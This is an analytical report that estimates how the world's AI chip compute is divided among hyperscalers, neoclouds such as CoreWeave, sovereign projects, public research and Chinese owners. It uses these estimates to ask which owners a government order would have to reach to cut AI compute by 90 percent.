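Suppose that governments had ordered the five hyperscalers to switch off all their AI chips at the end of 2025. They would have stopped most of the leading developers' work, but not all of it. SpaceXAI's 554,000 H100e at Colossus would have kept running. So would the chips that OpenAI rented from CoreWeave, which owned about 780,000 running H100e in total but also had other customers:

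6.13 − 0.55 = 5.6 million H100e, or 91 percent of the developers' compute

6.13 − 0.55 − 0.78 = 4.8 million H100e, or 78 percent

The true figure was probably between these two. It is likely lower now, because Anthropic has begun to rent from SpaceX and CoreWeave.

The order would also have stopped about as much computing for other purposes. If 70 to 80 percent of the hyperscalers' chips were installed, they had 10 or 11 million H100e running, and the leading developers used around 5 million of these. The rest served advertising and recommender systems, AI features in products such as Google Search, and cloud customers, some of whom may run software for hospitals or banks.

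Governments couldn't exempt those uses and still cut the world's AI compute by 90 percent. Switching off everything the hyperscalers own would cut it by only 71 percent, so they would need all of that and at least another 19 percentage points from other owners. Exempting half of Meta's compute for its advertising business would shrink the cut by nearly 6 points.

Orders to the developers would affect much less compute. If OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI had all stopped work, up to 38 percent of the world's running compute would have gone idle, at least until the cloud companies found new customers for the rented part. That falls short of a 90 percent cut, but such orders could still be the better choice for a government that only wants to halt the most advanced AI work.

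### When the owner is hard to name

Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company appears to control them, without strict legal or financial tests. This is more useful for a shutdown than a legal definition would be, because the company in control is the one that can turn the chips off. But a shutdown order has to name someone legally bound to obey it, and the company in control isn't always the sole owner.

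Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI expects similar arrangements at Meta's planned Hyperion data center. Other companies have borrowed against their chips. Investors and lenders probably can't switch anything off themselves, but they could go to court if a long shutdown stopped the income that repays them.

When a company leases the building that houses its chips, a government can also go to the landlord. If Oracle ignored an order about its chips at Abilene, for example, a government could tell Crusoe, its landlord there, to cut the power.

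Hyperscalers also rent chips from other owners. Microsoft probably accounted for 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and it provides some of the compute it rents from neoclouds to its own customers. A developer could therefore think of Microsoft as its supplier while using chips that CoreWeave owns. An order for Microsoft to idle the chips it owns would not cover those rented chips.

The largest change is that AI developers have begun to acquire chips of their own. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, with about 1 gigawatt due in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that each one needs about 1,700 watts, including the equipment around it:

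1,000,000,000 watts ÷ 1,700 watts = about 600,000 chips

600,000 × 2.3 = about 1.4 million H100e

This is more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it would also give Anthropic 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026.

It isn't clear that Anthropic will legally own the chips, though. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* describes the first gigawatt as part of an agreement with Google Cloud, which would normally mean Google owns the chips and Anthropic rents them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone are working with Broadcom on the financing, and that Broadcom closed the first $35 billion for Anthropic's gigawatt in June. Depending on the contracts, the owner could be Anthropic, Google or a company that the investors set up for the purpose.

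The same partnership aims to provide more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, while all the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue now total 15.7 gigawatts. If the partnership builds even half of what it plans and the hyperscalers don't own the chips, an order addressed only to those five companies will not cover one of the largest blocks of AI compute in the world.

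## Neoclouds, company server rooms, universities and national laboratories

By Epoch AI's estimate, the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Everyone else had about 5.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). SpaceX, the neocloud CoreWeave and Chinese companies that bought through official channels account for a little under half of that. AMD chips outside the hyperscalers make up a further slice:

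5.8 − 0.55 (SpaceX) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 1.2 (China) − 0.4 (AMD chips) = 2.8 million H100e

Starting from Nvidia's chips alone gives a somewhat larger number. The hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia's 13 million H100e:

13.0 − 7.8 (hyperscalers) − 0.55 (SpaceX) − 0.85 (CoreWeave) − 0.4 (China) = 3.4 million H100e

That is 26 percent of Nvidia's compute, in line with Epoch AI's statement that roughly a quarter of it belongs to none of the owners it tracks. The two results differ mainly because the 60 percent is approximate. The remainder was therefore about 14 to 17 percent of the world's AI compute. Because this is more than 10 percent, a 90 percent cut has to include some of these owners, and nobody has published a full list of them.

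### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud and the easiest to measure, because it sells shares to the public and rents out AI chips as nearly its whole business. Before its stock market listing in March 2025, it had to file a document called an S-1 with US regulators. The filing gave 53,000 GPUs (the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used the difference to work out how much power each new chip needs:

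290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

Almost all of the new chips were H100s or the closely related H200s. These use 1,454 watts each according to server specifications, so the filing's two figures are consistent.

For 2025, CoreWeave reported its power each quarter but not its chips. Its running capacity grew by 490 megawatts, to 850. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China and switched them on between five weeks and three months after Nvidia sold them. The newer Blackwell chips need about 2,100 to 2,250 watts each, including the equipment around them. The result is about 247,000 chips added in 2025:

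249,000 + 247,000 = about 497,000 GPUs running, or 781,000 H100e

CoreWeave also had chips waiting for power. If it bought them about five weeks ahead, it already held some 40 percent of what it would install in the first quarter of 2026, which was perhaps 170 megawatts:

0.40 × 170 megawatts ÷ 2,200 watts = about 31,000 chips, or 78,000 H100e

Epoch AI lists the waiting chips as 79,000 GPUs, but that figure fits its totals only if it is in H100 equivalents. With these chips included, Epoch AI estimates a total of about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000 H100 equivalents.

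The range is narrow, but a different assumption about the mix of chips wouldn't raise it much. If every chip CoreWeave added in 2025 had been a Blackwell, its running fleet would have been about 4 percent larger.

Epoch AI checked the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for the older chips and $3 for Blackwells, with customers paying for 80 percent of the hours. The fleet should then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. This is weaker support than it looks, since most of the expected revenue comes from chips that CoreWeave had already disclosed:

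249,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.80 = $3.5 billion

Only $1.4 billion of the expected revenue depends on the estimate for new chips. If CoreWeave had added a fifth fewer, the total would fall by 6 percent, and the check would still look fairly good.

A second check applied the compute per megawatt of Oracle's Abilene campus, which Epoch AI put at 864 H100e at the time, to CoreWeave's power. This gives 734,000 H100e for CoreWeave. Epoch AI has since raised its Abilene figure to about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, which would put CoreWeave above a million. But the two are not very comparable, because Abilene runs Blackwells while about half of CoreWeave's power went to older chips. Applying the new ratio only to CoreWeave's Blackwells lowers the total to about 800,000, although this assumes that Epoch AI's split between the two generations is correct.

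### CoreWeave in 2026

CoreWeave's running power doubled in the first nine months of 2026. The Energy Mag reported 1.5 gigawatts at the end of June, after an increase of nearly 500 megawatts in three months. By the end of September it was over 1.7 gigawatts, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. If the new chips were all Blackwells:

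850 megawatts ÷ 2,170 watts = about 392,000 chips, or 980,000 H100e

781,000 + 980,000 = about 1.76 million H100e

That would be nearly 6 percent of the roughly 31 million H100e then running worldwide, up from about 5 percent at the end of 2025.

The same revenue check now matches less closely. At the rents and usage that Epoch AI assumed, CoreWeave's average fleet in the third quarter should have earned about $3.9 billion. It earned $3.66 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. CoreWeave's managers said that prices rose about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the quarter. If those increases had applied to the whole fleet, revenue should have exceeded the estimate. Long contracts at older prices probably explain part of the gap. Some of the power that CoreWeave counts as active may also have been waiting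 for chips, or for customers to accept them. A range of 1.6 to 1.8 million H100e therefore seems safer than a single figure.

Contracted power is a poor guide to how much capacity is running. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives reported 2.9 gigawatts under contract and about 0.59 gigawatts running. A year later, the company had 4.6 gigawatts under contract and 1.7 gigawatts running.

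CoreWeave had 49 data centers in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. It had about 1 gigawatt running at the time, an average of around 20 megawatts per data center. Many of these sites would be too small for Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites. A government with authority over CoreWeave could cover all of them with one order.

A long pause might bankrupt the company under that order. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt in September and paid $846 million in interest over three months, Global Data Center Hub reported. At that rate, it would owe more than $3 billion a year in interest with no rent coming in. Buterin proposes a pause of one or two years. By the end of it, lenders or bankruptcy buyers could own the chips, so the order would have to bind them too.

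### The other neoclouds

Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If "larger" refers to compute, those 15 companies had at most about 850,000 H100e between them at the end of 2025, or 57,000 each on average.

CoreWeave has an interest in repeating the claim, and a ranking by revenue or power would give a somewhat higher or lower estimate of the other neoclouds' compute. But Epoch AI took a quick look of its own and found no other neocloud close to CoreWeave in scale, which broadly supports the claim.

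The cap says nothing directly about companies further down the list. A rough guess is possible if sizes fall with rank, so that the second-largest of these companies has half as much compute as the largest, the third has a third as much, and so on. Companies ranked 16th to 50th would then have about 36 percent as much as the first 15:

0.36 × 850,000 = about 300,000 H100e

American and European neoclouds other than CoreWeave would have at most about 1.15 million H100e in total. This estimate assumes a pattern of company sizes, but the total isn't very sensitive to that pattern, because 35 companies would have to be nearly as large as the 15th-largest to add much more.

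Under the same pattern, the four largest companies after CoreWeave would have at most about 540,000 H100e together. Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe are the likeliest candidates. None of them has disclosed enough for a reconstruction like CoreWeave's:

- **Nebius and Lambda** both have revenue that is a small fraction of CoreWeave's. Nebius is growing, and in November 2026 it was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest Rubin systems.
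- **Nscale** has agreed to supply Microsoft with 200,000 Blackwell chips. These would come to about 500,000 H100e, enough to make Nscale a much larger owner than the cap for 2025 suggests, but they were not yet running in July 2026.
- **Crusoe** rents out its own chips as well as developing campuses such as Abilene for others. An analyst who credited it with Oracle's chips there would count a million H100e twice.

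The claim about the next 15 companies may still hold. CoreWeave's running power grew 2.9-fold in the year to September 2026, and Nvidia's quarterly sales to customers other than hyperscalers grew about as fast. If the claim holds, the upper limit on those 15 companies' compute has risen to 1.8 million H100e.

It leaves out neoclouds in Asia and the Middle East. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, and most seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian clouds. Those chips are part of the 2.8 to 3.4 million, so some of what looks like neocloud hardware in the sales figures is in China.

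### Sovereign AI projects

Nvidia attributes about 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue to sovereign AI projects. On revenue of $194 billion, that is about $29 billion. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold roughly 9 million H100e that year, and smaller customers pay a little more per chip, so:

0.15 × 0.96 × 9 million = about 1.3 million H100e

That is around 40 percent of the remainder, but most of it does not belong to a separate group of owners, because local neoclouds own many of the projects. Nvidia has said that the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nebius is based in the Netherlands and Nscale in the United Kingdom, so they probably own part of the hardware that Nvidia calls sovereign AI.

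Adding the 850,000 H100e for the 15 neoclouds to the 1.3 million for sovereign AI could count some chips twice. If half of the sovereign chips belong to companies among the 15, the correct total is 1.5 million H100e, not 2.15 million. The difference of 650,000 H100e is more than SpaceX owned at the time.

A single cluster can be counted even more often than that. *AI Server Demand Is Becoming Three Markets* (Bajarin, 2026) describes how a manufacturer books the sale of the servers, a neocloud reports them as assets, a hyperscaler reports a commitment to rent them, and an AI developer announces the capacity as its own. Bajarin's remedy, like Epoch AI's, is to assign all hardware to its owner, so the chips in Nscale's contract with Microsoft count once, under Nscale.

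Plans cause a larger error than double counting. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists Nvidia chips by owner and separates running systems from announced ones:

| Project | Chips | Compute | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | up to 600,000 | 1.5 million H100e | not yet running |
| South Korea's national program | 260,000 | 650,000 H100e | not yet running |
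| Mistral's Bruno, France | 13,800 | 35,000 H100e | running |
| Deutsche Telekom's Munich cloud, Germany | 10,000 | 25,000 H100e | running |

The two running systems in the table, both owned by companies, together have less than 3 percent of the compute planned in Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

The index is useful for looking up individual machines but far too incomplete for estimating totals. In July 2026, it counted about 100,000 Blackwells running in one common type of system and 20,000 in another, while Nvidia's chief executive had put shipments at 3 million by October 2025. The index also lists 110,000 chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 as still being installed, half a year after Epoch AI judged that they were running. Air Street Press calculates that just under 5 percent of the largest group of Blackwell projects it tracks has been deployed, but this figure probably depends more on which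 systems companies discuss publicly than on how many they have built.

### What Nvidia's revenue shows about other buyers

Some companies buy AI chips for their own use instead of renting them, usually to keep control of their data or because steady use makes owning cheaper. Tesla, the clearest case, told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training at the end of September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips into that unit. This total is about 4 percent of the remainder. A list of known clusters would have left out nearly half of it, since Air Street Press puts Tesla's Cortex cluster at only 66,000.

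Few other companies publish such a number. The best indirect evidence comes from Nvidia, which in May 2026 began to divide its data center revenue into two groups. One is "Hyperscale", which Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) describes as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other is "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", or ACIE, which covers everyone else. The figures for August to October come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), and the earlier ones from Nvidia's own tables:

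| Period | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to January 2026, as first published | $105.6 billion | $88.1 billion | 45% |
| The same period, after a revision | $123.8 billion | $70.0 billion | 36% |
| February to April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| May to July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| August to October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

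The first two rows cover the same sales. Nvidia moved one customer from ACIE to Hyperscale because the customer's business model had changed, and recalculated the earlier quarters. That customer had spent $18.1 billion in a year, more than 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue.

Nvidia didn't name the buyer. SpaceX fits the description, because it agreed to rent chips to Anthropic in May 2026, in the quarter when Nvidia made the change. The purchases also ranged from $0.3 billion in one quarter to $8.4 billion in another, as they would if the buyer were filling a few giant sites. If the guess is right, SpaceX bought about 840,000 H100e that year, well above the 554,000 that Epoch AI had found running at SpaceX's Memphis sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method for SpaceX tends to lag behind deliveries. The remainder calculated at the start of this section would then be too large by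 at least 300,000 H100e, because it would include chips that SpaceX had bought but not yet installed.

The revenue split is good evidence that hyperscalers' share of sales is shrinking. ACIE sales nearly tripled in the year to October 2026, while Hyperscale sales rose by 71 percent. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that customers other than hyperscalers would come to make up roughly half of the data center business.

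However, half of Nvidia's revenue corresponds to much less than half of the world's compute, mainly because it leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips. Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment, and a year's revenue covers only the chips sold that year, while a shutdown also has to deal with chips bought earlier.

The figures still allow a rough update. ACIE customers spent $120 billion between February and October 2026. If a dollar still bought as much compute as in 2025, with the same small adjustment for price:

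$120 billion ÷ $194 billion × 9 million × 0.96 = about 5.3 million H100e

CoreWeave probably took about 1 million of that, leaving 4.3 million for everyone else. Adding the 2.8 to 3.4 million from 2025 would bring the remainder to 7.1 to 7.7 million H100e, or 18 to 20 percent of the 39 million sold worldwide by the end of September.

An 18 percent share for the remainder is probably near the top of the plausible range, because the hyperscalers alone hold an estimated 68 percent. Subtracting them, SpaceX, CoreWeave and the Chinese and AMD chips from 2025 leaves about 7.2 million H100e, and some of those must be Chinese or AMD chips sold in 2026. The remainder has grown, but its share of the world's compute may not have changed much.

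The number of chips in company server rooms can't be determined from the ACIE figures, because a neocloud that rents out a whole campus of hardware falls in the same category as a bank with two racks in its basement. The category totals 5.3 million H100e, so private companies can't have bought more than that minus what the neoclouds bought. A better estimate has to come from subtracting everything else.

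### Universities and public laboratories

Public research machines are the best-documented part of the remainder. Governments usually publish exact chip counts for national supercomputers, and researchers rank these machines by speed. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia chips, each as fast as one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic.

The total is small. Air Street Press counts 460,904 running chips of the H100's generation. Subtracting the large private clusters it names leaves everything else on its list, including JUPITER, Isambard-AI in the United Kingdom and Alps in Switzerland:

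460,904 − 200,000 (Colossus 1) − 66,000 (Tesla) − 49,152 (Meta) − 42,000 (CoreWeave) − 24,000 (the neocloud Voltage Park) = about 80,000 chips

The index also lists 41,208 older A100s, equal to about 13,000 H100e. Even if public institutions owned everything left in both groups, they would have only 93,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the compute sold by July 2026.

This omits machines without Nvidia chips. AMD's MI300A, for example, goes mainly to scientific computing at places such as the US national laboratories. AMD chips outside the hyperscalers totaled about 400,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and commercial clouds must have bought some of them. Counting them all as public research would raise its total to about 500,000 H100e, or 2.5 percent of the world's stock, but the true share is probably 1 percent or less.

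Argonne, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago, is installing 110,000 Blackwells in two systems, Solstice and Equinox. They would provide about 275,000 H100e, which is three times the limit for all the Nvidia-based public machines on the list but only 0.7 percent of the stock in September 2026.

Small university clusters are much harder to find, and no list covers them. If 10,000 laboratories around the world each had 16 H100e, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty:

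10,000 × 16 = 160,000 H100e, or 0.4 percent of the stock

A government planning to cut compute by 90 percent could leave all of them alone, because they account for less than a twentieth of the 10 percent that would remain.

### Who is visible and who is not

With these estimates, what remains for companies' own server rooms and for clouds outside the United States and Europe is the least certain number of all. If the American and European neoclouds had the full 1.15 million H100e that the cap allows, then at the end of 2025:

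high estimate: 3.4 − 1.15 − 0.12 (Tesla) − 0.1 (research) − 0.3 (smuggled) = 1.7 million H100e

low estimate: 2.8 − 1.15 − 0.12 − 0.1 − 1.6 = less than zero

The low estimate is impossible, since Asian clouds and private companies certainly own some chips, so at least one of its inputs must be too extreme. About a million H100e, or 5 percent of the world's compute, is a reasonable guess. The share could be closer to 10 percent if the neoclouds fall well short of their cap.

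| Holder | Compute, end of 2025 | Owners | Quality of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million H100e | 1 | good, from company filings |
| Next 15 US and European neoclouds | up to 0.85 million | 15 | good for listed companies, poor for others |
| Smaller US and European neoclouds | up to about 0.3 million | dozens | poor |
| Tesla | 0.12 million | 1 | one company statement |
| Public research, Nvidia chips only | about 0.1 million | dozens of large machines | very good, except for small clusters |
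| Smuggled into China | 0.3 to 1.6 million | unknown | very poor |
| Other clouds and company server rooms | perhaps 1 million | probably thousands | very poor |

Sixteen neoclouds could therefore hold up to 1.7 million H100e, or 8.5 percent of the world's compute. The publicly traded ones publish quarterly accounts, and all of them advertise for customers, so a government could draw up this part of its list in a few days. National supercomputers are just as easy to identify but add very little compute.

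Nvidia's unsold chips, which the ownership figures omit, are also easy to find. Nvidia reported $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. Companies normally record inventory at cost, and Nvidia's products sell for about four times what they cost to make, so that inventory could have become as much as $84 billion of sales, more than Nvidia's revenue for that quarter. Much of it was presumably parts and unfinished products.

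Server manufacturers probably have the best records of the owners at the bottom of the table. Nvidia only estimates which customers receive the chips it sells through manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, but the manufacturers have the invoices and delivery addresses. A handful of them could identify thousands of first buyers, including banks and small clouds that have never announced a cluster. Their records are less useful once a buyer resells its servers or a liquidator auctions them after a bankruptcy, because the new owner may not appear in Nvidia's or the manufacturer's records.

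## Chinese compute and why it is hard to see

Some of the AI chips that small clouds and server makers buy from Nvidia end up in China, where outsiders have found few of the buildings that house them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, too little for China to block a 90 percent cut by staying out. But the estimate omits smuggled chips and those designed by China's smaller chip companies. Including them brings China's share to about 10 percent, the threshold for blocking such a cut.

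### Chips that China bought openly or made itself

The fullest breakdown by model comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chips | Number | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 H100e |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 H100e |
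| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 H100e |
| Nine smaller Chinese designers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 H100e |

Nvidia made several chip models for China because of American export rules. In October 2022, the United States restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the data exchange and sold China the resulting A800 and H800. A year later, stricter limits on arithmetic ended those sales, so Nvidia designed the much weaker H20, which it sold there until April 2025.

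The foreign chips and Huawei's total 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8 percent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Huawei supplied 60 percent of the 1.16 million, although Nvidia delivered more chips.

Huawei's lead depends on counting chips by their rated speed. According to Epoch AI, its chips probably deliver less than their ratings suggest because its software is far less mature than Nvidia's. The H20's rating, by contrast, understates how well it runs finished AI models. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at this because it moves data in and out of memory quickly. If each H20 counted as a full H100 for running finished models, China's H20s would outweigh everything else in the table combined.

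The smaller designers add about 1 percentage point to China's share. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, accounts for the most, with about 70,000 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

### Estimating what smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence of sales inside China.

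For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that compute. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. The prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million of it reached China, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the total did.

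The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to 111,000 H100e, though Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone to China.

Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody caught. It assumed that the allegations are about 80 percent accurate and that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of the trade:

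282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = about 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median for this method is lower, about 530,000 H100e, presumably because it also discounts individual cases such as Megaspeed. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. In the calculation above, a rate of 10 percent would give 2.3 million H100e, and 80 percent would give 280,000.

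For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores. Epoch AI assumed that a seller typically handles between 200 and 12,000 chips a year and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through them. The median result is 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range than the first method's.

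Other reporting also suggests that a large market exists but gives less information about its size. The Financial Times found that Chinese buyers had spent over $1 billion on banned chips in about three months of 2025. Nvidia told the newspaper that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, but considered the sellers' numbers unreliable.

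The final range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the results of the two methods, which shrinks the range if their errors are independent, but both methods rely on some of the same press reports. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e adds little independent support, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on earlier work from CNAS. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

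Trade records are more independent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing servers had the same mix of chips and prices as those in the Supermicro case:

($3.8 billion − $0.6 billion) ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 = about 180,000 H100e

Some of the gap may have innocent causes, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But Malaysia is only one route, so a total of several hundred thousand H100e is believable.

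### Moving smuggled chips into China's total

The world total already includes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI assumes that they did not come from hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceX. They therefore have to come out of the remainder:

Remainder: 2.8 to 3.4 million − 0.66 million = 2.1 to 2.7 million H100e

China: 1.16 million + 0.20 million + 0.66 million = 2.0 million H100e

Adding the smuggled chips to China's total without subtracting them elsewhere would count them twice. Older figures leave them out of China's total, because Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data only on April 30, 2026, more than three weeks after it published the 5 percent figure.

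The smaller Chinese designers' chips do add to the world total, which rises to about 20.2 million H100e. China's share at the end of 2025 then depends mainly on smuggling:

| Smuggled compute | China's total | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million H100e | 1.65 million H100e | 8% |
| 0.66 million H100e | 2.0 million H100e | 10% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 3.0 million H100e | 15% |

Estimates of Huawei's last shipments of 2025 vary, and the higher estimates would add about half a percentage point to each row. Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on customs data, is also about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's headline total is higher, at 2.8 million H100e, because it includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

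China's share, like that of Huawei's chips alone, is larger when measured in watts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put it at around 11 percent. If an agreement measured the cut in megawatts, China would therefore be slightly more able to block it.

### Purchases and production in 2026

The largest potential change to China's compute supply in 2026 was the export of Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. The US government licensed sales to China, but Epoch AI found that shipments had not begun by the end of January. Tom's Hardware describes a deadlock in which American regulators require Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing has told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia's forecasts include no revenue from data center chips in China.

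A settlement could quickly increase China's compute. The think tank CFR considered a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in a year. Those chips would provide 3 million H100e, more than China's likely total at the end of 2025.

For now, most growth has to come from Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Most are Ascend 950s, which have only about half of an H100's speed, compared with 0.77 for the older 910C. Huawei probably made the 950's silicon smaller because its Chinese manufacturer produces too many defects in large pieces. The expected output is:

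1,070,000 Ascend 950s × 0.5 + 430,000 Ascend 910Cs × 0.77 = about 870,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own figure is 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The 910Cs also depend on foreign memory chips that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Revenue is a rough check on the chip count. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, or $8,000 per chip if it sells all 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950. Many of the chips have cheaper memory, and Huawei keeps some for its own data centers, so the figures may be compatible. But the revenue gives no reason to think the chip count is too low.

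Nearly all of these chips will probably stay in China. Huawei has postponed selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet Chinese demand, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

A rough update to the end of September starts with the 2.0 million H100e from 2025. Huawei probably added about 0.55 million, since the better 950s were due only late in the year. Suppose that the smaller designers added 0.2 million and that smuggling either stopped or continued at its 2025 pace:

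low: 2.0 + 0.55 + 0.2 = 2.75 million H100e

high: 2.75 + 0.36 = 3.1 million H100e

With about 39 million H100e sold worldwide by then, China's share would have fallen to 7 or 8 percent. It would still be about 12 percent if smuggling in 2025 and 2026 was at the top of Epoch AI's range.

### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site has 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent.

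Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't house many AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones have much denser cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

The operating estimate is lower because not all of the racks are in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the occupancy rate reported for the surrounding development zone, about 76 percent:

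286 megawatts × 0.76 = 217 megawatts

Three of the four buildings, with a combined 170 megawatts, appear to be running. At each, some of the cooling fans left colored smears in satellite images, which happens when the blades are moving. One also had what looked like water vapor above its cooling towers. The fourth should open by the end of December 2026.

To estimate the site's chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. The 90 percent range for the site's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

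Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2, so it is a large site by power but a fairly small one by compute.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match Horinger. One is Huawei's campus in Wuhu, which Epoch AI now puts lower, at 53,000 H100e. The other is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates it at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts.

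Including Alibaba's site in Zhangbei (about 32,000 H100e), these sites total roughly 290,000 H100e, about a tenth of China's estimated compute. If the rest were in sites the size of Horinger, there would be 30 to 35 more of them. Since the search found hardly any that large, most of the missing compute is probably in smaller sites.

### Why outsiders find so few Chinese sites

Missing permits and roofed substations partly explain why only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September catalogue were Chinese. Chinese government figures suggest that another reason is that the chips are spread out. By the end of June 2026, China had 52 AI computing facilities with more than 10,000 chips each, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026). Chinese companies had nearly 5 million AI chips at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. To hold all of them, the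 52 facilities would need an average of about 94,000 chips each, almost as many as Horinger has. If they averaged 20,000, they would hold only about a fifth of the chips.

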